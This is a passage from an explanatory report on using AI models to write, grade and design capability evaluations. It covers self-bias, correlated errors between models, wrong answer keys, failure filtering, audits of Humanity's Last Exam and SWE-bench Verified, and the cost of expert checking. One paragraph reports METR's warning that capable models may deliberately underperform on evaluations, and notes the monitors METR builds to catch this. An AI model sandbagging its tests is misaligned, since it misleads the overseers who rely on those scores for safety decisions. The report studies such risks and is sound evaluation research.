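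| Both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. All three models showed more bias when they wrote and graded than when they only wrote, but Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed even more when they only graded. The evidence for compounding is therefore strongest for Claude, although the texts differed, so the results aren't strictly comparable. Grading produced more bias than writing for all three models, so an evaluator who can change only one thing should probably stop using the generator as the grader.

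Models generated text that was easier for them to translate when they also had to write a reference translation. Gemini's own translations from Bemba scored 2.7 on MetricX-QE (lower is better) when it had to supply a reference, and 8.5 when it wrote only the text. The other two models showed smaller differences in the same direction. This is a small-scale version of the circularity problem, because a model that has to provide the answer tends to choose questions it can answer.

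Self-bias persisted even when the models wrote only the texts. Although the instructions called for varied topics and styles, each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts. In Bemba and Aymara, the languages examined most closely, 22% of Gemini's texts repeated the same words over and over. Gemini was somewhat better than the other models at cleaning up such passages when translating them, which gave it a small advantage on its own faulty texts.

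More varied text was a partial remedy. From each model's 200 texts, the team selected the 50 that were least like the rest and compared them with the 50 that were most alike:

| | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only, most alike | −0.24 | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| Writing only, most varied | −0.17 | −0.20 | 0.05 |
| Writing and grading, most alike | −0.40 | −0.28 | −0.69 |
| Writing and grading, most varied | −0.25 | −0.27 | −0.60 |

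Variety helped all three models when MetricX-QE did the grading. When the models also did the grading, it helped Gemini, made a modest difference for Claude and did almost nothing for GPT-4.1. This would be expected if most of the problem came from graders favouring their own translations.

The effect was weaker in languages the models handle well. In a second task, where the models wrote and graded ordinary chat prompts, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias in English or Korean, though GPT-4.1's bias was about −0.2 in both, much the same as in Bemba. Dangerous-capability tests are mostly in languages that models handle well, which is some reason to worry less about style. However, Xu and colleagues suspect that a model falls back on its own habits where it has little knowledge, and that could happen in an obscure area of laboratory technique as easily as in Bemba.

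### Smaller effects once flawed items are gone

More recent results suggest that self-bias can be small. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had several models write roughly 16,700 questions on computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Automatic checks removed about 11% of them, including some that were ambiguous or had wrong answer keys. On the rest, models usually had only a small advantage on questions written by models from the same developer.

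On the English computer-science questions, GPT models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on questions written by their own family than on the others, and Gemini models scored 1.8 points higher. Qwen models scored 3.1 points lower and Claude 9.1 points lower. These differences in raw accuracy combine any self-bias with differences in question difficulty. Qwen's questions were the hardest, with an average score of 85% against about 89% on the others, which is enough to explain Qwen's deficit. Claude's questions were also harder than average, but only by about three points, so most of its deficit remains unexplained. Claude's result comes from a single model answering 243 questions.

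The small advantages are consistent with Yuan and colleagues' finding that wrong answer keys cause most self-bias, because Zheng and colleagues had removed many of the wrong keys before they measured it. This confirmation is indirect, because Zheng and colleagues did not report the advantage before filtering.

### Whether a successor repeats the generator's mistakes

In the worked example, the successor repeated two of the generator's 20 errors. Nobody has measured how often a real successor repeats its generator's errors, but research on correlated errors gives some idea of how similar different models' mistakes are.

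Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models answering questions with up to ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. In this larger group, sharing a developer raised agreement by about seven percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about eight. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared developer and architecture.

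Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. In a comparison of 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with their accuracy. Goel and colleagues warn that more accurate models may share blind spots, though the correlation they found on multiple-choice questions doesn't establish a cause.

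Some of this agreement may arise because a tempting wrong option can mislead many models that have little else in common. The benchmarks' answer keys may also be wrong in places, and two strong models that both answer a wrongly keyed question correctly would then count as sharing an error. This would happen more often as models improve, so it could account for part of the trend.

A successor is usually more accurate than its generator and often comes from the same developer. Both are reasons to expect its remaining mistakes to resemble those of other strong models. But because it makes fewer mistakes, it may repeat only a few of the generator's errors, as in the example, even if most of its own errors are shared. In that case, wrong answer keys would still mainly understate its ability.

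Shared mistakes cause more trouble when models check one another's answer keys. Suppose a generator has keyed 12 questions wrongly and a second model also gets six of them wrong. If the two agree 60% of the time when both are wrong, the second model will confirm three or four of the wrong keys, compared with about two if it chose at random among the three wrong options. A rule that keeps an item whenever two models agree on the answer would keep those wrongly keyed questions.

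A grader can also favour a model that makes similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were correct. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine graders gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Using a separate model as the grader therefore only partly solves the problem, particularly if the target's developer also made the grader.

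### False alarms and false reassurance

Yuan and colleagues define self-bias as covering only inflated scores, which cause false alarms. Scores that are too low give false reassurance, which is the more serious error, so evaluators need to consider each fault in a test separately.

A style shared with the generator inflates a successor's scores. If the two models learned from much the same text, the generator's phrasing may be easier for the successor to interpret, and a grader from the same family may rate the successor's answers more highly for similar reasons. This causes a false alarm by making the successor look more capable than it is, though the effect of phrasing was small in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

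Wrong answer keys raise the score of the model that wrote the test and lower the score of a much stronger successor. They therefore distort results most when capability has jumped, which is when evaluators most need an accurate result. They can also make a developer's records understate progress from one model to the next.

A generator's blind spots can leave topics out of a test. These omissions give false reassurance, and correcting the answer keys or rephrasing the questions doesn't fix them. The experiments on self-bias can't detect them either. Yuan and colleagues' figure for the choice of questions reflects how well a generator does, relative to other models, on the questions it chose to ask. If all seven models leave out the same topic, none of them gains an advantage and the figure doesn't change. The small contributions of 18% and 11% are therefore no evidence that generated tests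 cover the right topics.

### Mixing generators

Yuan and colleagues' remedy for self-bias, also called Silencer, uses several generators at once and has four parts:

1. Each generator sees the attributes that all the others have listed and combines the best of them before writing its questions.
2. The generators rephrase one another's questions at random, so that no single style dominates.
3. Each generator looks at the other models' answers to its questions and reconsiders its own keys.
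4. The system combines the tests and gives more weight to those that rank the models much as the combined test does. It repeats this until the weights settle.

To judge the results, the team also calculated how closely models' scores on the generated tests correlated with their scores on human-written ones. In mathematics, with BenchMaker as the starting point, they found:

| Version of the test | Self-bias | Correlation with the human-written test |
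|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| With steps 1 to 3 | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| Several generators with equal weight | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| Several generators with adjusted weights | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Averaged over three subjects and two methods of writing questions, self-bias fell from 0.113 to about 0.01, and the correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The extra work used about 30% more tokens.

Pooling the questions achieved most of this. In a pool from five generators, each model wrote only a fifth of the questions, so its advantage shrinks accordingly. Its relative score also falls on the questions its rivals wrote, where they have the advantage. These gains and losses largely cancel, and would do so even if every generator wrote poor questions. The higher correlation is therefore better evidence that the tests improved.

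Reconsidering the answer keys in step 3 left most of the wrong ones in place. The share of correct mathematics keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, and Gemini's keys became slightly less accurate. A perfect model would still lose about 11 percentage points on a test marked with these mathematics keys. Mixing generators makes a test fairer to the models that wrote it, but much less so to a successor that is stronger than all of them.

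With equal weights, increasing the number of generators from three to seven reduced self-bias from 0.031 to 0.008, while quadrupling the number of questions without adding generators made almost no difference. Adjusting the weights helped little with only three generators, because the system could not reliably identify the most biased tests.

The weighting could also be counterproductive in a dangerous-capability test. If one generator's test covers a skill that the others omit, it may rank the models differently, and the system will give it less weight. An evaluator looking for unexpected abilities would want to examine that test more closely.

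The strongest model is also not always the best choice of generator. Zheng and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.37) between how well models answered questions and how well they wrote them. Models that had more of their questions thrown out also tended to have remaining questions that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones. The comparison covers only six question-writers, but it suggests that bad questions can cause a high failure rate on a generated test.

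Evaluators can look for such problems by running models whose relative strength they already know and checking whether the scores put them in the right order. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Factory*, built this check into a system that turns code changes at Meta into tests for coding models. A deliberately trivial test failed the check, as did five broken graders. When the team shuffled the models' labels to remove any true order, tests passed in at most 1.4% of simulations. Shahidi and colleagues regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for a valid test. In the worked example, the generator scored 75 and the successor 78, which is the right order, so a check on order alone would not reveal the 20 wrong keys.

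It would be better to look for wrong keys among the items the successor failed. In that example, it lost points on 22 items, 18 of which had wrong keys. An expert who reviewed only those 22 would find nearly all the errors, and correcting them would raise the successor's score from 78 to 96. That is slightly above its true score of 94 because the two mistakes it shares with the generator would still count as right answers.

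## Expert ratings: evaluations that models designed

Comparing models' scores can expose wrong answer keys and favouritism, but it can't reveal a topic that every generator leaves out. An expert has to judge whether what a test measures is worth measuring. The nonprofit METR asked models to design whole new evaluations and had its own researchers score them. By one account, the researchers found none of the designs useful.

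### METR's evaluation-design task

METR could have used models' help in designing evaluations. It is best known for a plot of models' "time horizons", which rates each model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the tasks behind the original plot mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, and by February 2026 models had nearly saturated even an expanded set. METR therefore had to design much longer tasks.

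*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November 2026, presented evidence on how far public models could accelerate AI research and development. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article about the update, describes two tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR researchers to score. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

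Accounts of the evaluation-design result differ:

- MIT Technology Review, as Newsroom America summarises it, reported that METR's researchers did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful.
- The same article reported that some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, had reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

If the bar is lower than it sounds, METR's researchers could place a design just above it and still not consider the design useful. A design might meet a minimum standard by being coherent, original enough and possible to run, without helping METR learn anything it wanted to know. On either wording, METR did not get a model-designed evaluation that clearly met its needs.

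Designing an evaluation is a larger job than anything the question-writing systems did. The designer has to choose a capability, find tasks that depend on it, decide how to score them and work out what the scores mean. In SEC-bench and CVE-Factory, people made all of those decisions before a model wrote anything, and the models followed a fixed pattern to rebuild flaws. METR's result doesn't contradict the evidence that models can produce hundreds of working test items, because METR's models had more difficulty with the steps that people had done in the other projects.

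It also fits a wider gap between how well models do on work that a program can check and on work that it can't. On the original plot, the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. Training by trial and error drove much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can reward a correct answer, but it is harder to apply where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good. A second summary, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), adds that OpenAI had found a similar gap that week, with its models doing worse on tasks that employees had assigned them than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite.

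### How far to trust the ratings

How much follows from a result of "no useful designs" depends on how many designs the researchers scored. If each design independently has a probability $q$ of being useful, the probability that none of $n$ designs is useful is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no successes:

| Designs scored, none useful | Highest plausible share of useful designs |
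|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

Even after ten failures, therefore, one design in four could still be useful, an excellent rate for an organisation short of ideas. A hundred failures would be much stronger evidence that useful designs are rare.

The raters are another source of error, because experienced researchers often disagree about which work is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this in *TASTE*, using AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only preferences in which researchers had reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals. Even after this selection, they estimated that a human researcher would agree with the preferred choice only 77% of the time, compared with 50% by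 chance. Disagreement over an unselected batch of evaluation designs is probably greater. Raters who all work at METR may agree more often, but partly because they share an idea of what METR needs.

Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs of proposals. The margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so this is barely distinguishable from guessing. A model that can't tell which of two proposals experts would prefer will also struggle to choose which of its own designs to submit.

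TASTE is itself partly a generated test, and its results are encouraging. An older Anthropic model wrote the proposals, and a stronger Anthropic model fell well short of human researchers at choosing between them. The answers came from the researchers' preferences, so the generator did not supply them, as in the mathematics and knowledge tests. Some of the difficulty comes from noise in those preferences, though, since even people don't get near 100%.

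METR's researchers rated designs, and a design's rating may not predict how well it works. A shortcut like the misconfigured router in Zero Energy may go unnoticed until a model finds it, and a dull-looking design might reveal an unexpected ability. In a stronger experiment, researchers would mix designs by models and people, hide who wrote each one, build a random selection, and run them on models whose relative strength is already known. They could then see whether highly rated designs distinguish the stronger models from the weaker ones better than poorly rated designs do. The human designs would provide a needed comparison, because many ideas from professional evaluators presumably fail too, and it's hard to judge the models' failure rate without knowing the human one.

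Such an experiment would be slow, and there is little time for testing before a release. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it had ten business days of access through Anthropic's API and used five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, which is graded mostly by timing the run. Ten days is enough to run many timed attempts, but not to build several new evaluations and find out whether they work. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the evaluation, though METR approved the final text.

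A low rating is also evidence only of what the model did when asked. METR's progress report warns that capable models may limit their performance on evaluations, and METR has been improving its monitors to catch deliberate underperformance. Nothing suggests that models held back on the design task, but raters can't easily tell from a mediocre design whether the model was unable or unwilling to do better.

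The designs METR judged concerned AI research rather than weapons. METR's staff and the companies that train the models both know AI research well, so it was probably a favourable subject for the models. If the models can't yet satisfy METR on that subject, they probably can't design a sound evaluation of laboratory skill in virology.

Cybersecurity evaluations may be easier to design because an outcome such as recovering a protected password is simple to state and can be confirmed by a program. The ability to accelerate AI research is much vaguer, so a designer has to decide what would count as evidence of it.

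### Novelty, technical detail and feasibility

The closest evidence on biology comes from an exercise that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Teams used the model on two scientific scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, and graders scored their reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests.

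Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, not even the best one overall, which came from a team of phage experts. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work. Anthropic concluded that it was very capable at literature review and computational analysis, but poorly calibrated about novelty and which technical details matter.

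Applying these findings to test design takes some inference because nobody in the exercise was writing a test, but a test author needs to make the same judgments.

A model that overestimates the novelty of its test items will rate a disguised old item as new. Changing names in the code, for instance, barely lowered models' success on Honarvar and colleagues' hacking challenges. In biology, a model might change the organism and quantities in a published troubleshooting problem and rate the result as new. A target model that had memorized the original would pass, and evaluators would mistake its recall for laboratory skill.

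Misjudging technical details would do the most harm in a rubric. Suppose a rubric for a plan to grow yeast gives one point for each of ten details. Nine are good practice, such as labelling the flasks, and the tenth is sterilising the equipment, without which other microbes take over the culture. A plan that omits only sterilisation scores 9 but fails in the laboratory, while a plan that includes sterilisation and four other details scores 5 and might well work. The rubric ranks the two plans in the wrong order, but a reviewer who checks its lines one at a time would miss the problem because each line is true.

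Feasibility matters because a model's failure at an impossible task gives false reassurance. In biology, someone has to recognise an unworkable procedure from its written description, and reports written with the model's help scored badly on feasibility. The model may not be the only cause of the low scores, since the teams worked under time pressure and had operational problems with the software around it.

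Anthropic relies on these weaknesses in judging how dangerous its models are. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats that model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, partly because it still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model. These weaknesses limit its ability to replace scarce experts. The experts who could write hard biology tests are scarce for much the same reasons. A model that could judge novelty, feasibility and decisive details well enough to write those tests would no longer have some of the weaknesses that Anthropic now treats as evidence that a model is less dangerous. Biology evaluators may therefore not have a model that can write these tests well until about the time they most need to have finished testing it with tests that people wrote.

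Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, but he doubts that this kind of exercise would give warning before a model does. The scores improve modestly with each release, and he expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining failings.

### Misreading a test's results

A test's author also has to notice when the test has gone wrong. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that staff regularly do at Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI. They graded the output by the standards they apply to colleagues, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%, and Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

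The tasks they describe include graphic design and planning research projects, but not building a benchmark. The closest task was a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra evaluated other models. It set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, this mistake would make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a target can complete 80% of a set of attacks if it has enough tokens. If a low limit cuts off 22% of its runs at random, it will complete only about 62%. In practice, the limit would probably cut off the longest and hardest attacks most often, so the test would lose the items that evaluators care about. The empty answers are fairly easy to spot in the logs, but someone has to read the logs before the score goes into a safety report.

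This is one incident, and newer models may avoid it, but they still fall short overall. In November, Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on Epoch's tasks, and none met the standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

### One good idea out of many

An evaluator might reply that this doesn't matter much, because a model can produce a hundred designs for very little money and only one has to be good. If 2% of designs are useful and the designs are independent, a batch of 100 has an 87% chance of containing at least one useful design.

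Someone still has to find the good designs among those a model writes. Suppose a model writes 1,000 designs, of which 20 are good, and an expert reader accepts 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. The reader will accept 18 good designs and 98 bad ones, so only about one in six of the accepted designs is good. If a second reader, equally accurate but with independent errors, reviews those 116, about 16 good designs and 10 bad ones will remain. That is a usable shortlist, but it takes 1,116 expert readings to produce, so whether the method is worthwhile depends on how long each reading takes.

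Models could do the first sort, but on present evidence they would discard many of the good designs. If one of eight designs is good and they compete in a three-round knockout, a judge that picks the better of two designs 60% of the time, as Fable 5 did in TASTE, would keep the good one 22% of the time. A judge as accurate as TASTE's human researchers would keep it 46% of the time, and choosing at random would keep it 12.5% of the time. The contest may be easier than TASTE if the good design is obviously better than the rest. Having the same model vote repeatedly would help little if its mistakes come from consistently poor judgment.

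The designs are also not really independent, because a generator can omit the same route to harm from every one. Asking for more designs helps with bad luck and poor execution, but much less with omissions that every design shares.

The reply is more convincing if people take over from the model earlier. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. AutoBencher's results also support an earlier handover, since people wrote harder questions when they worked from topics that a model had found. An evaluator could ask a model for a page of one-line ideas, which takes a few minutes to read, and have a specialist develop the best ones. A low rating for a model's finished design would then matter less, because nobody would plan to use that design unchanged.

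Models are also getting better at designing evaluations. Within a year, their designs went from "clearly below" to "borderline above" METR's bar. The improvement may be larger than those ratings suggest, because a useful evaluation has to be hard for current models, and a design that would have helped METR in 2025 may be too easy now. If METR's researchers judged usefulness by what they needed at the time, models had to improve just to stay the same distance below the bar. If the standard was fixed, the change in ratings represents less progress.

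Two verbal grades can't establish a rate of improvement in either case. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Epoch's experience suggests that improvement may come one task at a time. It dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and its staff have partly automated that step. Evaluation design could reach that point too, although a bad evaluation is harder to recognise than a bad chart and may look fine until a dangerous model passes it unnoticed. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), published a week before METR's update, still describes good evaluations as hard to build, even though Anthropic's staff can use some of the strongest models in the world.

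## Audits: errors in hard items and the cost of expert checking

Since 2025, researchers have audited several hard, widely used tests and found wrong answer keys, questions that omit necessary information and graders that reject correct answers, often in items that experts had already approved. The audits show how hard checking is, but because people wrote most of these items, they don't show how often models make mistakes when writing test items.

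### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, collected 2,500 difficult academic questions with the help of $500,000 in prizes. Leading models tried to answer each question first, and only the questions they got wrong were kept, a method called failure filtering. The team logged 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the filter and went to expert reviewers. Each received one to three reviews in the first round.

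In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. It found about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify its answer fully. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions it had vetted in response. Scale AI, which built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, then ran its own check and found an error rate of 18%. Some of the gap may come from the "misleading" category, which could include defensible but contested answers.

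Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 HLE questions for *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted it eight times, and the team's own experts decided whether to approve it. They approved 668 questions (27%) unchanged. Two groups of experts independently proposed corrections to questions that looked repairable, and the team approved another 1,143 (46%) after revision. The team could not settle the remaining 689, because experts disagreed or the question needed knowledge that nobody on the project had. The defects included faulty notation, so the 46% is not a rate of wrong answers. But eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

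The causes of model failure have been studied most closely for the physics questions. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions. It failed 98. Doctoral students in physics reviewed those 98 and attributed 86 failures to a defective question or answer key, four to the grader and eight to the model.

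One of the 86 asks about the apparent angles between four stars, and requests the value of

$$\frac{1-\cos\theta_{14}}{1-\cos\theta_{34}}.$$

The answer key gave $-\sqrt{2}$, but the correct value is $2-\sqrt{2}$. The answer can't be negative, because a cosine is never greater than 1 and so neither the numerator nor the denominator of this fraction can be negative. Somebody had derived the correct formula and then made an arithmetic mistake in the last line. A reviewer could have caught this in a minute without knowing any relativity, but only by checking whether the answer was possible.

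Two reviewers examined 196 items across Humanity's Last Exam and three other physics benchmarks and disagreed on 56 of them (29%), so a third reviewer had to decide. In 13 of the disputes over Humanity's Last Exam, one reviewer blamed the item and the other blamed the model. The final count of model errors was only eight, so it depends heavily on how the third reviewer settled those 13. All the reviewers had also read an AI-written preliminary review, which could have pushed them towards the same mistakes.

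GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions rose from 47% to 79% without the 86 defective questions. The new score slightly overstates its performance relative to other models, because Ansari and colleagues looked for defects only among the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. Any defective question that it passed and other models failed stayed in.

For two other benchmarks, experts reviewed items whether or not a model had failed them. Specialists had written both sets, but the reviewers found defects in 30 of 50 questions about condensed matter and in 21 of 56 challenges from CritPt, a collection of research-level problems.

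### Programming tasks and unpublished physics problems

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it is correct. OpenAI selected the tasks in 2024 with more care than most benchmark makers take, having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidates.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, asks whether the tasks that models still failed were hard or broken. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

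- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct repair didn't need. One test required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a model had trouble with them, so 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole set. But even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of the benchmark.

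Flawed tasks can also reward the wrong ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not mention. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and drew on the software's later release notes. A good programmer who had never seen those notes would have failed the task.

An audit of failed repairs can't find incorrect repairs that pass the tests. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that when researchers ran stricter tests on SWE-bench Verified, 17.7% of the median system's accepted repairs were wrong. The benchmark's original tests therefore make models look weaker on some tasks and stronger on others, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

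A model's correct answers exposed errors in the answer key of *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). Physicists contributed 50 unpublished research calculations, mostly by altering a problem they had already solved in a paper. The organisers kept problems whether or not models could solve them. GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have made several mistakes, but when the organisers went back to the contributors, they found subtle errors in the human solutions. After the corrections, all the disputed answers were right, and the model scored 49 out of 50 at a cost of less than $3 per problem.

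These contributors were specialists adapting their own calculations, so they were about as well placed as authors can be to get the answers right. Their corrected keys may still contain mistakes. The organisers rechecked keys where Astra disagreed with them, and this check would have missed any error that Astra shared with the physicist. Some contributors had used AI to help solve their problems, which makes shared errors more likely.

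The one problem that no model solved has a planted solution. Its author started from an equation, computed the curve it produces, and asked for the equation. This is only weak evidence that planting a solution can make a problem too hard for a stronger solver, because the intended solution also depends on a loose reading of the question's terms, and the models may have failed for that reason instead.

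### How failure filtering concentrates errors

Failure filtering is meant to get hard items from a generator. An evaluator has the generator draft many items, runs the best current model on them and keeps the ones that model gets wrong.

Suppose a generator drafts 1,000 items, of which 100 are flawed. A current model solves 90% of the 900 sound items and matches none of the flawed answer keys. A filter that keeps only the items the model fails will keep 90 sound items and all 100 flawed ones. Flawed items then make up 53% of the filtered set, compared with 10% of the drafts.

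In general, if a share $f$ of the drafts is flawed and the model solves a share $a$ of the sound ones, the flawed share after filtering is

$$\frac{f}{f+(1-f)(1-a)}.$$

The better the model, the worse the result:

| Sound items the model solves | Sound items left | Flawed items left | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 92% |

A flawless successor would score 47% on the filtered test in the middle row. Evaluators would probably be pleased with this test because it would seem hard, with plenty of room for higher scores. Before the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47% on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The match is a coincidence, but those questions had also gone through a failure filter, and 88% of the ones GPT-5.6 Sol still failed were defective.

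The assumption that the model never matches a flawed key is too pessimistic if the generator also does the filtering, because a model tends to repeat its own wrong answers. If it matched 75 of the 100 flawed keys, the filter would remove those items, and 22% of the remaining items would be flawed. The filter would not remove items that are impossible to answer, such as those with missing information.

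The 190 failed items are also the best place to look for errors. At three hours of expert time per item, checking all 1,000 drafts would take 3,000 hours. Checking only the failures would take 570 hours, find all 100 flawed items and leave 90 sound ones that the current model can't solve, which works out to 6.3 hours per sound item. Failure filtering is harmful when the evaluator skips this check or gives reviewers only a few minutes per question.

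### When checking costs more than writing

Having a model draft items saves expert time only if

$$\frac{\text{hours to check one draft}}{\text{yield}} < \text{hours to write one item},$$

where the yield is the share of drafts that survive the check. If writing an item takes an expert 10 hours and checking a draft takes 3, a yield of 20% means that each accepted item costs 15 hours, so the expert would do better to write items from scratch. At a yield of 50%, each accepted item costs 6 hours and the generator is worth using. The two methods cost the same at a yield of 30%.

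This rule is somewhat biased against the generator because it leaves out the time needed to check expert-written items, which the audits suggest need checking too. If human drafts also take 3 hours to check and 80% of them pass, each accepted item takes 13 ÷ 0.8 = 16.25 hours, and the generator breaks even at a yield of about 18%. An evaluator who compares unchecked human items with checked generated ones could reject a method that saves time.

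Measured yields vary a lot. In *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025), university teachers typically had a model write at least 15 multiple-choice questions to get five good ones, a yield of one third at best. By the rule, using the model is worthwhile if writing a question takes more than three times as long as judging one, which is plausible for a short quiz. About one in seven of the biothreat prompts that Ackerman's team collected survived filtering. At three hours per check, each prompt kept would take 21 hours of checking, although the team's filtering was presumably much quicker.

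For hard items, the time needed for checking is the more worrying number. One TheoPhysEval problem took its contributor about a day, because he could adapt his own earlier calculation. Chandra and colleagues estimate that other experts, without help from AI, would have needed several days to reconstruct the old calculation and do the new one. A checker who has to redo the work can therefore spend longer on an item than its author did, in which case model-written items would save no expert time even at a yield of 100%. Reading a worked solution is faster, but a reviewer who reads it first may repeat the author's mistake. For CritPt and the condensed-matter questions, Ansari and colleagues asked reviewers to outline their own approach before they opened the reference solution.

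Grading programs also need checking, and writing one can take more work than writing the task. Dong and colleagues report that the evaluators in OSWorld, a benchmark in which models operate a computer, took twice as much effort per task as the tasks themselves. If an item concerns weapons, the reviewer also needs clearance and secure access, which makes reviewers' time harder to find.

A low yield also makes the finished test worse, because no check catches every flawed draft. If a reviewer accepts every sound draft and 10% of the flawed ones, the error rate among accepted items is 9% when half the drafts are sound and 29% when only a fifth are.

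### Ways to save expert time

The least expensive remedy is to filter out flawed drafts before an expert reads them. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts are sound and an automatic check removes 60 of the 80 flawed ones. The expert then reads 40 drafts, half of them sound, and the expert time per accepted item falls from 15 hours to 6. If the check also removes five sound drafts, the figure is 7 hours, which is still worthwhile because drafts cost almost nothing to produce. It is no longer worthwhile if those five drafts are the most original or the hardest.

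If an item has an executable solution, running it proves that the task is possible, but not that it is fair. Every task in SWE-bench comes from a repair that programmers had already made, and that repair passes the tests written to go with it, so all 82 of the flawed tasks would have passed this check. The human repair passed because its author had chosen the function name that the tests required.

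Several models or people can independently attempt an item without seeing the answer key. If they agree on a different answer from the key, the key may be wrong. Zhai and colleagues used repeated attempts this way, as evidence for the experts who made the final decision. They also found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or answer, so it could help in choosing which items to review. Agreement is weaker evidence when the solvers are models that make the same mistakes. If nobody can solve an item, this method can't distinguish a very hard item from a broken one, so it works worst on the items that evaluators want for testing a later model.

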